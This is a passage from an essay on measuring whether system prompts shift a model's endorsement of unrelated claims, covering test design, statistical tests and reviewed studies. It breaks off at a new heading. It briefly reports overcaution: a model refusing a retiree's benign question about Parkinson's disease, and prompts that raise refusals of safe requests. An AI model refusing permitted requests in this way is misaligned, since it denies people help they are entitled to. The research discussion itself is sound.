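Each question needs a fresh context. Helm and Priebe (2026) note in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* that survey researchers have long known that question order affects people's answers. When a model answers several questions in one context, its earlier answers become part of the input for later ones. If a prompt changes one answer and that answer then influences the next ten, the tester may count eleven effects of the prompt instead of one. A developer who cares about long conversations can also test a shared context, but as a separate condition with the questions in random order.

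The form of the question also matters, and the order of the answer options can matter far more than the wording of the instruction. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four families of models on factual and opinion questions. For each question, they calculated the share of variants that produced the most common answer. Rewording the instruction left this share at 0.91 on average, while reordering the options cut it to 0.41, and to 0.33 for opinion questions. So in every condition, each claim should appear equally often with "true" first and with "false" first.

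The tester also needs a negated version of each claim, such as "The minimum wage should not rise", because language models can show acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever statement they see. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) treats this bias as a risk of agree-or-disagree scales and adds open-text questions as a check.

Repeating a question reduces noise, but only up to a point. Suppose a test has $n$ claims and asks each one $K$ times. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the average is

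$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variation between claims and $\sigma^2$ is the average variation between answers to the same claim. Only the second term shrinks with $K$. If the endorsement rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, asking twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two-thirds. More claims are therefore usually a better use of money than more repeats. So are more wordings: Helm and Priebe got more statistical power for nearly every model from 20 paraphrases asked five times each than from five paraphrases asked 20 times each.

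A reasonable design might use two polarities, four wordings and five runs of each, which makes 40 answers per claim in each condition.

### Run a rerun and a placebo

The test compares four conditions: the baseline, a rerun of the baseline, a placebo prompt and the prompt under test. The rerun shows how much the measurements move when nothing has changed. Kaplan sampled each of 40 model configurations twice and compared the two samples on the self-interest questions. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Ten such cases would have meant that the procedure was faulty.

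Small effects are hard to interpret without rerunning the same setting. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models about 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off, and took the majority of three answers in each setting. The majority verdict changed on between one and nine scenarios, depending on the model, but the three answers within a single setting disagreed on up to seven. Reasoning may well explain most of the nine changes, since majorities are steadier than single answers. A second set of three answers in the same setting would have shown how often the majority changes by chance.

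The placebo controls for the effect of adding any text. For the car company, it could be "The showroom is open from nine until six on weekdays", which keeps the business setting but is unrelated to the climate. Kaplan used a closely matched control in an experiment on prompts. Each question came after 100 medical exchanges, with harmful answers in the test condition and correct answers in the control. The model's responses differed little or not at all between the two conditions, and the comparison could reliably detect a shift of 2.5 points on the self-interest questions.

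Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, shows that a test without such a control can underestimate an effect. Han trained a model to write short, plain replies and then gave it social questions with too little information to answer. The retrained versions named an answer 0.82 points more often than the original did. Control versions, trained on the same questions as the retrained ones but with ordinary replies, did so 1.53 points less often than the original. The new style therefore made a difference of about 2.3 points, but a before-and-after comparison would have shown only 0.82.

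It also helps to run the opposite prompt, in this case "Over their lifetime, petrol cars are better for the climate than electric cars". If the company's sentence raises endorsement of a higher minimum wage and the opposite sentence lowers it, the cause is much more likely to be the sentence's content than its length or tone.

### What to measure

The **flip rate** is the share of claims on which the majority answer differs between two conditions. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show the direction of a change or count changes that don't cross 50%.

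The **signed change** is the average change in endorsement over $n$ claims:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[E(q_i \mid p) - E(q_i \mid 0)\big]$$

It includes those smaller shifts, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. For associated claims, the tester should decide beforehand which answer usually goes with the target claim in politics and count movement towards that answer as positive.

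A **distance between answer distributions** doesn't cancel in this way. A common choice is the total variation distance, which for one claim is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\big|P(a \mid p) - P(a \mid 0)\big|$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers. Suppose a model always chooses the midpoint of a five-point scale at baseline, and under the prompt chooses each extreme half the time. Its average answer hasn't changed, but $D$ is 1, the maximum. The distance has no direction, though, and it is above zero even for two samples from the same model, so it is only meaningful next to the distance for the rerun.

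**Consistency between a claim and its negation** helps to separate a change of view from a change in readiness to agree, which psychologists call a response criterion. Write $\Delta_{+}$ for the change in endorsement of the claim and $\Delta_{-}$ for the change in endorsement of its negation. Then

$$\text{change of view} = \frac{\Delta_{+} - \Delta_{-}}{2}, \qquad \text{change in yes-saying} = \frac{\Delta_{+} + \Delta_{-}}{2}$$

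If endorsement of a higher minimum wage rises from 60 to 75 and endorsement of its negation rises from 35 to 50, the model has only become more likely to agree. If endorsement of the negation falls from 35 to 20 instead, the whole 15 points is a change of view. A model can be perfectly consistent about a claim and its negation even when its view has moved far from the baseline, so measuring consistency under the prompt alone can't show whether there was spillover.

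### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester asks a model about 400 unrelated claims. At baseline, the model's majority answer is "agree" for 220 of them. The majority answer changes for 12 claims in the rerun, 24 with the placebo and 48 with the tested prompt, so the flip rates are 3%, 6% and 12%. Of the 48 claims, 38 go from agree to disagree and 10 go the other way. With the tested prompt, the model agrees with 192 claims, a net fall of 28, or 7 percentage points.

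Could chance produce such an uneven split? McNemar's test, which the statistician of that name published in 1947, considers only the claims that flipped. Let $b$ be the number that flipped one way and $c$ the number that flipped the other way. If the prompt has no overall direction, each flip is like the toss of a fair coin. Then $b$ has an expected value of $(b+c)/2$ and a variance of $(b+c)/4$. The squared distance from the expected value, divided by the variance, simplifies to

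$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(38-10)^2}{48} \approx 16.3$$

If there were no real direction, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 16.3 less than once in 10,000 tests.

The test is powerful because it compares responses to the same claims under both conditions. The fall from 220 out of 400 to 192 out of 400 is 7 points, with a paired standard error of 1.7 points. If a tester treated the two results as separate surveys, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the fall would be only just significant.

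Suppose the 48 flips had instead split 24 to 24. The flip rate would still be 12%, but the net change and McNemar's statistic would both be zero. Kübler and colleagues found a real example when they compressed a model in two ways. One method flipped 8.7% of the model's scores with no detectable loss of accuracy, while the other flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. They measured right and wrong answers, not endorsements, but the arithmetic is the same. They conclude that tests should use the direction of flips, not their number, because harmless changes also cause flips.

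That suits their purpose, which is to detect a model getting worse. It doesn't suit a test of conservativeness, where 24 flips each way would still be 48 changed answers. The placebo provides a comparison. The majority answers under the prompt and under the placebo differ on exactly those claims that flipped under one and not the other, which is at most $48 + 24 = 72$ claims. McNemar's statistic for whether the prompt flips more claims than the placebo is therefore at least

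$$\frac{(48-24)^2}{72} = 8$$

So even with no overall direction, the prompt would have flipped significantly more claims than the placebo did.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A prompt passes the test only if there is good evidence that its effects are small. A non-significant result isn't such evidence, because a test with few claims will miss most effects. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that no test can show that a difference is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a margin the tester chooses. The tester tries to reject both the hypothesis that the true change is above the margin and the hypothesis that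 it is below minus the margin. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies between these two limits.

Take a second invented prompt, which flips 14 of the 400 claims, eight one way and six the other. The net change is 2 claims, or 0.5 points. Its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{400}\sqrt{14 - \frac{2^2}{400}} \approx 0.94 \text{ points}$$

and the 90% interval is $0.5 \pm 1.645 \times 0.94$, or about −1.0 to 2.0. With a margin of 3 points, the prompt passes. If the tester had used only 40 claims and seen five flips, three one way and two the other, the difference would also have been non-significant. But the interval would have run from about −7 to 12, which settles nothing.

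| Invented result | Flip rate | Net change (points) | McNemar's statistic | 90% interval for net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 claims, 38 and 10 flips | 12% | 7.0 | 16.3 | 4.2 to 9.8 |
| 400 claims, 24 and 24 flips | 12% | 0 | 0 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| 400 claims, 8 and 6 flips | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| 40 claims, 3 and 2 flips | 12.5% | 2.5 | 0.2 | −6.7 to 11.7 |

The 24-to-24 prompt also passes this equivalence test, although it changed the answer to one claim in eight. A tester therefore needs a second equivalence test that compares how many claims the prompt flips with how many a control flips. The 14-flip prompt flips two more claims than the rerun, an excess of 0.5 points. Even if the two sets of flips don't overlap, the 90% interval is about −1.6 to 2.6 points, so the 14-flip prompt passes the second test too. The 24-to-24 prompt fails it, because it flips 9 points more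 than the rerun and 6 more than the placebo.

Both tests assess the set of claims as a whole. The tolerance version of the standard is stricter because it limits the change in endorsement of each claim, and checking that takes many runs. For a claim with 60% endorsement, a tester would need about 1,440 runs in each condition to estimate the change with a 90% interval of ±3 points.

There is no universal rule for the margin. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a practical decision and reporting the answer. The car company might decide that a net change in 12 claims out of 400 would not matter to it, which gives the margin of 3 points. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. I think this is a poor rule for prompts, since the company with the smallest testing budget would get the most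 lenient standard. Researchers should set the margin before they see the results. Kaplan used 5 points when planning the experiments but acknowledges not having formally fixed it beforehand.

### Similar claims, single wordings and many comparisons

The calculations so far assume that claims move independently. If the 400 claims consist of 40 topics with ten claims each, a prompt that affects one topic may move all ten together, and ten flips are then little better than one as evidence. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. Let $d_{i,c}$ be the change on claim $i$ in topic $c$, minus the average change. Then

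$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \sum_i \sum_j d_{i,c}\, d_{j,c}}$$

The products increase the standard error when claims in the same topic move together. On one reading test, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. If the same ratio applied to the invented 7-point fall, its standard error would rise from 1.7 to 5.1 points. The 95% interval would then run from −3 to 17 points, so a highly significant result would become inconclusive.

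The wording of the system prompt creates a similar problem. Helm and Priebe divided paraphrases of one message about sneakers into two groups and had models playing shoppers respond to them. The two groups did not really differ, but a sign test, which counts how many shoppers lean each way, found a difference in more than 80% of trials in some settings. An odd phrase could push many shoppers in the same direction at once. The exact form of McNemar's test is a sign test on the flips, so it has the same weakness when every claim shares one system prompt. This matters for any claim about what a prompt "of this kind" does, but not if the tester only wants to know about that exact text.

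Their remedy is easy to adapt to this test. The tester writes several versions of the tested prompt, pairs each with a placebo, and averages the change over all claims for each pair. The tester then reverses the signs of these averages at random, many times, and counts how often the overall average is at least as large as the real one. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six pairs. Five pairs have only 32 patterns of signs, and two of these (all positive and all negative) give the most extreme averages, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With six pairs it is about 0.03.

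Testing many groups of claims also produces false alarms. If a tester checks ten independent topics at the 5% level and the prompt affects none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first failure. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies this correction to every comparison, including those a user might not want to report. Madur found that reasoning brought the five models closer together on disputed scenarios, with a p-value of 0.026, but notes that the result isn't significant after correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to a single test of whether any condition differs, which the tester can run on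 the four conditions here before comparing pairs.

### Forced choices and free answers

Most of these measures need an answer of "true" or "false", but users rarely ask for one. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to three models as multiple choice, as agreement scales and as open questions. In one item, a passage made clear that a boy was struggling with maths. When asked who was bad at maths, one model chose "undetermined" in the multiple-choice version and answered "The boy" to the open question. On the agreement scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths. Across the study, changing the format alone could reverse rankings.

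Researchers disagree about which way forced choice distorts answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found forced answers became closer to random after they corrected for option order and labels. It also reports that Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural effects without fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers across formats. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a tree, with and without a one-word limit. "Oak" was the most common tree, at 94% with the limit and 95% without it, but the limit considerably changed how the models ranked by the unusualness of their answers.

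A test of prompts compares conditions, so a distortion that is the same in every condition does less harm. The danger is a prompt that interacts with the answer format. The car company's prompt asked for less hedging, so it may turn "it depends" into a firm answer. A forced choice hides that change because it doesn't allow "it depends" under any prompt.

Leaving out the non-answers doesn't solve the problem, as Han shows in the Korean study, because the set of questions that get an answer then differs between conditions. Suppose that at baseline a model agrees with a claim in 60 runs, disagrees in 20 and declines to answer in 20. Under the prompt, it agrees in 60 and disagrees in 40. Agreement falls from 75% to 60% of the answers given, even though the model agrees as often as before. Reporting the number of agreements, disagreements and non-answers avoids this confusion.

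Asking for actions can give a different result again. Geng and colleagues measured models before and after debates, and 25% of Claude 4 Sonnet's stated choices changed, compared with 40% of the choices it made when it had to act. I would use forced choice for the main test, since it needs few resources and is easy to count, and repeat a sample of the claims with free answers.

### When another model reads the answers

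Free answers have to be classified, usually by another model. *Survey Response Generation*, for example, prompts a model to decide whether a statement expresses a preference for exactly one of the listed options and, if so, which. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that such judges make systematic errors, and that most studies still treat the judges' labels as correct or apply rough fixes.

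Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel if they are the same before and after a change. The algebra supports this up to a point. Suppose the judge recognises a share $s$ of real endorsements and wrongly reports endorsement in a share $f$ of the other answers. The measured rate is then

$$M = sE + f(1-E)$$

If $s$ and $f$ stay the same, a real change of $\Delta E$ is measured as $(s-f)\,\Delta E$. With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a 15-point change is measured as a 12-point change in the same direction.

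But the errors may change, because a system prompt often changes how a model writes. Suppose real endorsement remains at 60%, but terser replies cut $s$ from 0.9 to 0.8. The measured rate falls from 58% to 52%, and the tester sees a 6-point drop in endorsement that didn't happen. Han found evidence that errors can change in this way. Two automatic detectors looked for required warnings in a model's financial advice, and a measure of their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 across versions of the model. At least one detector must therefore have worked better on some versions than on others.

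How much noise a judge appears to add depends on whether the tester measures one judge's inconsistency or the differences between judges. Kaplan had one judge score the same replies twice, and the judge accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared three judges on safety questions and found that differences between them accounted for 44% of the variance. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, standard errors that ignored choices such as which judge to use were 53 to 70% too small. The judge's prompt can matter as well. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing the prompt's format moved scores by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model, though the effect varied with the pairing. Changing the temperature moved one judge's scores by at most 0.6 points.

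A very consistent judge can therefore still be consistently wrong about one condition. The best safeguard is to have people label a sample of replies from every condition, without knowing which condition each reply came from, and then to estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for each condition. A single accuracy figure for the whole study would not show the kind of difference that Han found.

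## Experiments on system prompts

Instructions such as "Be concise" and "Be careful" don't tell a model to endorse a particular claim, so there is no claim from which changes in its other endorsements could follow. Researchers have tested many such instructions, but most measured something other than endorsement, such as how a reply sounds, which facts it contains or whether the model refuses. A few came closer to measuring endorsement by asking models whether one sentence follows from another, or whether they agree with a political statement.

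### Style

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, tested whether asking a model for one style also changes others. They surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and picked 12 style words that often appear in prompts, including "concise", "expert", "polite" and "impartial". Three models (GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B) answered the opening messages of conversations from two public collections. The prompt named the topic and asked for one of the styles. For comparison, a neutral prompt named only the topic.

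A judge model compared each styled reply with a neutral reply to the same message and chose the one that showed a given trait more strongly. The win rate is the share of comparisons the styled replies won, so 50% means the instruction made no difference to the trait. The 12,200 messages gave 144 win rates, one for each pairing of the 12 requested styles with the 12 judged traits.

The models mostly wrote in the style they were asked for, but other traits of their replies changed too. Replies written under "be concise" won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Some effects were asymmetric. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient, winning 66% of comparisons, but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert.

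Asking for the lost trait as well doesn't always restore it. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to be both concise and expert, its win rate on expertise rose from 28% to 71%, but its win rate on conciseness fell from 81% to 48%. Asking for expertise alone gave almost the same two figures, so adding "concise" to the prompt had no visible effect. Other pairs combined well. For example, Qwen3-8B seemed more polite when asked for both politeness and efficiency (98%) than when asked only for politeness (70%).

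These are traits of the text rather than claims. A short reply may look less expert because it leaves out technical detail, even if the model would endorse every missing detail when asked about it. Another limitation is that the judge was a small model comparing single replies in artificial conversations. The result shows that a style instruction can affect traits well beyond the one it targets, but it doesn't show that the instruction changes what the model endorses.

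### Facts that drop out of a reply

An instruction that changes the length or focus of a reply can also change which facts the reply contains. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models four questions about quitting smoking. Each question came with one of 12 self-descriptions, from a 16-year-old student to a retired pharmacist. Without a system prompt, every model named prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults.

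Yousefi and colleagues then added a system prompt that required the same core facts for everyone, covering nicotine replacement, prescription medicines, withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks, but let the model adapt its tone. A script searched all 2,880 replies for seven kinds of fact. Average coverage rose in five models, excluding a question about pregnancy, where the prompt made an exception for medicines. The rise was clear in four models and within noise in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

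In the sixth model, xAI's Grok 4.3, coverage fell from 6.14 of the seven facts to 5.53. Mentions of quitting "cold turkey" dropped from 56% of replies to 4%, which Yousefi and colleagues attribute to the prompt's ban on methods without good evidence. But mentions of health risks also dropped, from 83% to 63%, even though the prompt asked for them. The replies shrank from 622 words to 296, and they think this is why fewer replies mentioned health risks.

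Shorter replies can't fully explain the drop in Grok's coverage, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies also shrank by almost half and its coverage rose from 4.41 facts to 5.77. Grok's coverage also had the most room to fall, since it started as the highest of the six. A developer who tested this prompt on Gemini would not have predicted its effect on Grok.

A model can leave a fact out of a reply and still endorse it. Nobody asked Grok whether smoking causes lung cancer, so it might have endorsed that claim in every run under both conditions. The script also searched for words without checking whether a reply recommended a drug or warned against it. But a missing warning matters to someone who reads only the reply, even if the model's endorsement of that warning hasn't changed.

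### Caution and the readiness to say yes

Suppose a developer adds the instruction "Only call a claim true if you are sure", and the model then calls fewer claims true. It may have become better at telling true claims from false ones, or it may have become less likely to call any claim true. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, distinguishes between these possibilities.

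The theory assumes that each claim produces some amount of evidence for its truth, and that the model agrees whenever the amount exceeds a threshold. True claims tend to produce more evidence than false ones, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The response criterion, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when a model should act, gives the usual estimates:

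$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the share of true claims the model agrees with (hits), and $F$ is the share of false claims it agrees with (false alarms). The function $z$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so $z(0.50) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A positive $c$ means the model is biased against agreeing.

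For example, a model might agree with 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones. The z-scores are about 1 and −1, so $d'$ is 2 and $c$ is 0. With the cautious instruction, the model might agree with 50% of the true claims and 2.3% of the false ones. The z-scores are then 0 and −2, so $d'$ is still 2, but $c$ has risen to 1.

| Invented result | True claims agreed with | False claims agreed with | $d'$ | $c$ |
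|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| With the instruction | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same relation in the other direction, to predict how often people say they recognise an item. Applied to claims, the relation implies that the language model should agree with a share $\Phi(d'/2 - c)$ of true claims and $\Phi(-d'/2 - c)$ of false ones, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Setting $d' = 2$ and $c = 1$ gives back 50% and 2.3%.

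This instruction would fail the tolerance version of the standard badly, because endorsement of the average true claim fell by 34 points. But the model separated true claims from false ones exactly as well as before. Only its threshold for endorsing a claim moved, so it would be misleading to say that it had changed its mind about the claims.

The percentage formulas for a claim and its negation would get this case partly wrong. Suppose each false claim is the negation of one of the true ones. Endorsement falls by 34 points in one group and by about 14 in the other, and the formulas would count half the difference, about 10 points, as a change of view. This happens because percentages are compressed near 0 and 100, so the same shift in the threshold changes them less there. Using z-scores removes the error if the evidence is normally distributed with about the same spread in both groups.

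#### The study of refusals

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied this theory to refusals. It treated an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as the "yes" response, so refusing an unsafe request was a hit and refusing a safe one was a false alarm. A lower $c$ meant that the model was more ready to refuse.

The study used eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority. One family told the model to answer directly, another to refuse harmful requests, and others to ask for clarification or to rely on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague "Be safety-first when responding" to precise conditions with a default for doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, which made 72 prompts, and the study tested them on 13 models.

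Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside variation due to the other factors, was .286 for the prompt family's effect on the criterion and .080 for its effect on discriminability. The average criterion was 0.302 under the refusing prompts and 0.553 under the answering prompts, and it was lower under the refusing prompts for all 13 models. For a model with a near-average $d'$ of 2.4, the formula implies that switching from an answering prompt to a refusing one raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%.

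Similarly, spelling out the rules more clearly made models refuse more, but it didn't make them reliably better at choosing what to refuse. The criterion fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for prompts with a default, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

The two eta squared values exaggerate the contrast somewhat. $d'$ is the difference between two z-scores and $c$ is half their sum, so independent random errors in the z-scores disturb $d'$ twice as much as $c$. This extra noise means the prompt can explain a smaller share of the variation in $d'$. The averages allow a more direct comparison. The gap of 0.25 in the criterion moves both z-scores by 0.25. The largest gap in $d'$ that Gupta and Tanwisuth single out is 0.21, between the answering and evidence prompts, and it moves each z-score by about 0.1. By that measure, the effect on the criterion was a little over twice as large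 as the effect on $d'$, rather than three or four times as large.

The evidence on the strongest models is limited. Ten open-weight models were tested on 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on only 28 to 30 because of the cost. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight of the requests were unsafe, so one changed answer moved a model's hit rate under a prompt by 12.5 percentage points. The criterion effect was still the larger one, both on that small set (.215 against .060) and for the ten open models on the full set (.360 against .063).

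The labels are another weak point. A small judge model sorted the replies, and one human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 replies from the frontier models. Most of the disagreements involved replies that withheld the dangerous part but offered safe help. These replies count as non-refusals, so a prompt that led the model to offer safe help instead of refusing outright would appear to make it more willing to comply.

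#### From refusals to endorsements

The method carries over easily to endorsements when each claim has a known answer. The tester replaces unsafe and safe requests with true and false claims, and refusing with agreeing. Caution then shifts $c$ in the opposite direction, because a cautious model refuses more but presumably agrees less. Contested claims are harder, because nobody can sort "The minimum wage should rise" into the true or false group. A tester could instead group claims by whether the model endorsed them in a separate set of baseline runs. Then $d'$ would show how well the prompted model still separated the claims it had accepted at baseline from those it had rejected, and $c$ would show whether it had become more reluctant to agree in general.

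The size of the effect doesn't carry over to which claims a model endorses. Several of the prompts contained instructions on when to refuse, so they were meant to change refusals, but they had no instructions on when to call a claim true. Refusing is also an action, and a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply. Gupta and Tanwisuth say that they measured how refusals separate safe from unsafe requests, not how well models recognise harm.

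*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines judgements instead of refusals. Open-weight models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, lowered the discriminability ($d'$) of the answers by 0.34 on average across the model families. This change came from training, not a prompt, but it shows that discriminability can change too. Tests of endorsement should therefore measure both discriminability and the criterion.

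Laubrock also shows that a shift in the criterion can be warranted. A judge who learns that nine texts in ten come from an AI should answer "AI" more readily. Under probability theory, going from even odds to nine to one should multiply the odds of an "AI" answer by nine. Base models adjusted too little when the prompt included such a rate. Most of the post-trained versions adjusted too much, so the rate justified only part of their shift.

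*Sensitivity or Criterion?* and the refusal study both examine what a model does rather than what it endorses. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) comes closer to endorsement because it applies signal detection theory to factual answers, but it varied the temperature, not the prompt. The idea that a cautious system prompt mainly moves the criterion for ordinary factual claims is therefore still a guess, though a reasonable one.

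### Roles

Developers often give a model a role, such as "You are an expert in chemistry", hoping for better answers. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tried 162 roles on four families of models with 2,410 factual questions. Overall, the roles did not improve accuracy. Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results improved it considerably, which suggests that different roles got different questions right. Some of that gain could be luck, since the best of 162 attempts will usually beat a single one. No method they tried could reliably pick the right role in advance.

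The more recent *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of 12 persona prompts on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, expert personas lowered accuracy in all four groups of subjects, and shorter personas did less damage. The same personas improved some open-ended work, such as extracting information from a text. A wrong answer to an exam question doesn't follow from the instruction to be an expert, so the making-explicit description explains little of the drop in accuracy. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model now endorses a particular false claim or is just choosing answers less reliably.

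Describing the user's role can have a similar effect. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), models often replied that they didn't know the answer to a factual question they had answered correctly when the user gave no description. One model mistook a retiree's question about Parkinson's disease for a request for medical advice and refused to answer. Such replies lower accuracy, but they don't show that the model rejects the correct answer.

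Historical characters make a harder test, because playing the role means giving false answers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models system prompts for 15 characters, such as Darwin. For each character, they wrote one group of claims the character would have accepted and another the character would have rejected, all false by modern standards. Darwin's first group included the claim that light travels through an "aether".

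Sturgeon and colleagues' main model, Llama 3.3 70B, stayed in character on every question about its identity. To see whether more than its words had changed, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier they had trained to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. The character prompts did not move the false claims into the region of true ones, but they did have a smaller effect. For all 15 characters, the claims the character would have accepted scored higher, relative to their starting point, than the claims it would have rejected.

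They also inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had made it earlier, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models defended the characters' false beliefs least often when the character came only from a prompt. Even after fine-tuning on in-character examples, the larger model defended them 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would also have accepted. It often gave up the claim while still speaking as the character.

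Answers given in character still count as endorsement under the definition, so a tester who asked the prompted model whether light travels through an aether could record a large rise in endorsement. But "answer as Darwin" asks for Darwin's answers, which makes that claim part of the target. A test for spillover would need claims on which Darwin and the model would already agree. The quick retreat under challenge also looks more like reciting a line than a change in what the model will stand by, and a tester can't distinguish the two with a single yes-or-no question.

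### Framing an inference

A prompt can direct a model's attention without changing its role. Kim and colleagues tested this with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people have labelled by whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A woman is playing a violin on stage" supports "A woman is performing" but leaves "The woman is famous" open. The models judged the same pairs under a neutral prompt and under three prompts that emphasised support, contradiction or missing information.

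In this direct test, the prompt changed which inferences the models accepted. With the neutral prompt, Mistral-7B accepted 91% of the inferences people had labelled as good. With a prompt that emphasised missing information, it accepted 58%. Qwen3-4B's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 75%, and SmolLM2-1.7B's fell from 92% to 67%.

The other results show how selective the changes were. Each figure in the table is the percentage-point change, from the neutral prompt, in how often the model gave the label that the prompt emphasised. The last column follows from the overall label rates that Kim and colleagues report, because the three groups of pairs are the same size.

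| Model | Emphasised label | Change on pairs where it is correct | Change on all other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Support | +8 | +32 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Contradiction | +16 | +12 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Missing information | +31 | +25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support | +1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Contradiction | +16 | +4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Missing information | +8 | +20 |
| Mistral-7B | Support | −2 | −6 |
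| Mistral-7B | Contradiction | +27 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | Missing information | +19 | +26 |

SmolLM2's answers depended more on the word emphasised in the prompt than on the sentences. When the prompt emphasised support, it classified nearly every pair as support, including most of those that people had labelled as contradictions. That prompt hardly changed the two larger models' answers, and Mistral accepted slightly fewer inferences under it. The other two prompts did change their answers. The contradiction prompt raised Mistral's overall accuracy from 62% to 71%, because Mistral had missed most of the contradictions under the neutral prompt.

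Much of this could be a change in the criterion, $c$. If nearly all of Qwen's mistakes under the missing-information prompt were pairs it wrongly left open, its $d'$ for recognising open pairs would have been about 2.3 under both prompts, while $c$ would have fallen from about −0.1 to −0.75. Qwen would then have distinguished open pairs from the others as well as before, but needed stronger support to accept or reject anything.

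The model accepts an inference from one ordinary sentence to another under one prompt and withholds it under the next, though neither prompt provides any information about violins or stages. A defender of the making-explicit description could say that the prompt only selected a stricter meaning of "follows", and that the model had both meanings available from the start. That may be what happened, but saying so concedes a good deal, because Brandom argued that logical vocabulary is expressive only if it leaves the old inferences unchanged.

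Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when models judged claims against evidence. Each claim came with a fixed set of sentences, and the model said whether they supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. A prompt that emphasised refutation cut the share of supported claims that Mistral recognised from 71% to 38% and raised the share of refuted claims it recognised from 11% to 30%. Qwen changed much less, staying at 92% on supported claims and rising from 92% to 94% on refuted ones. This task comes close to measuring endorsement, but the models were asked whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

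All three models are small. Each kind of emphasis had only one hand-written prompt, so odd wording could explain some of the differences. There was no placebo prompt or rerun of the neutral one. Kim and colleagues report that, depending on the model, 24% to 57% of the SNLI pairs received more than one label across the four prompts. These percentages aren't comparable with a flip rate between two conditions, because each additional prompt gives a pair's label another chance to change.

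### Text that has nothing to do with the question

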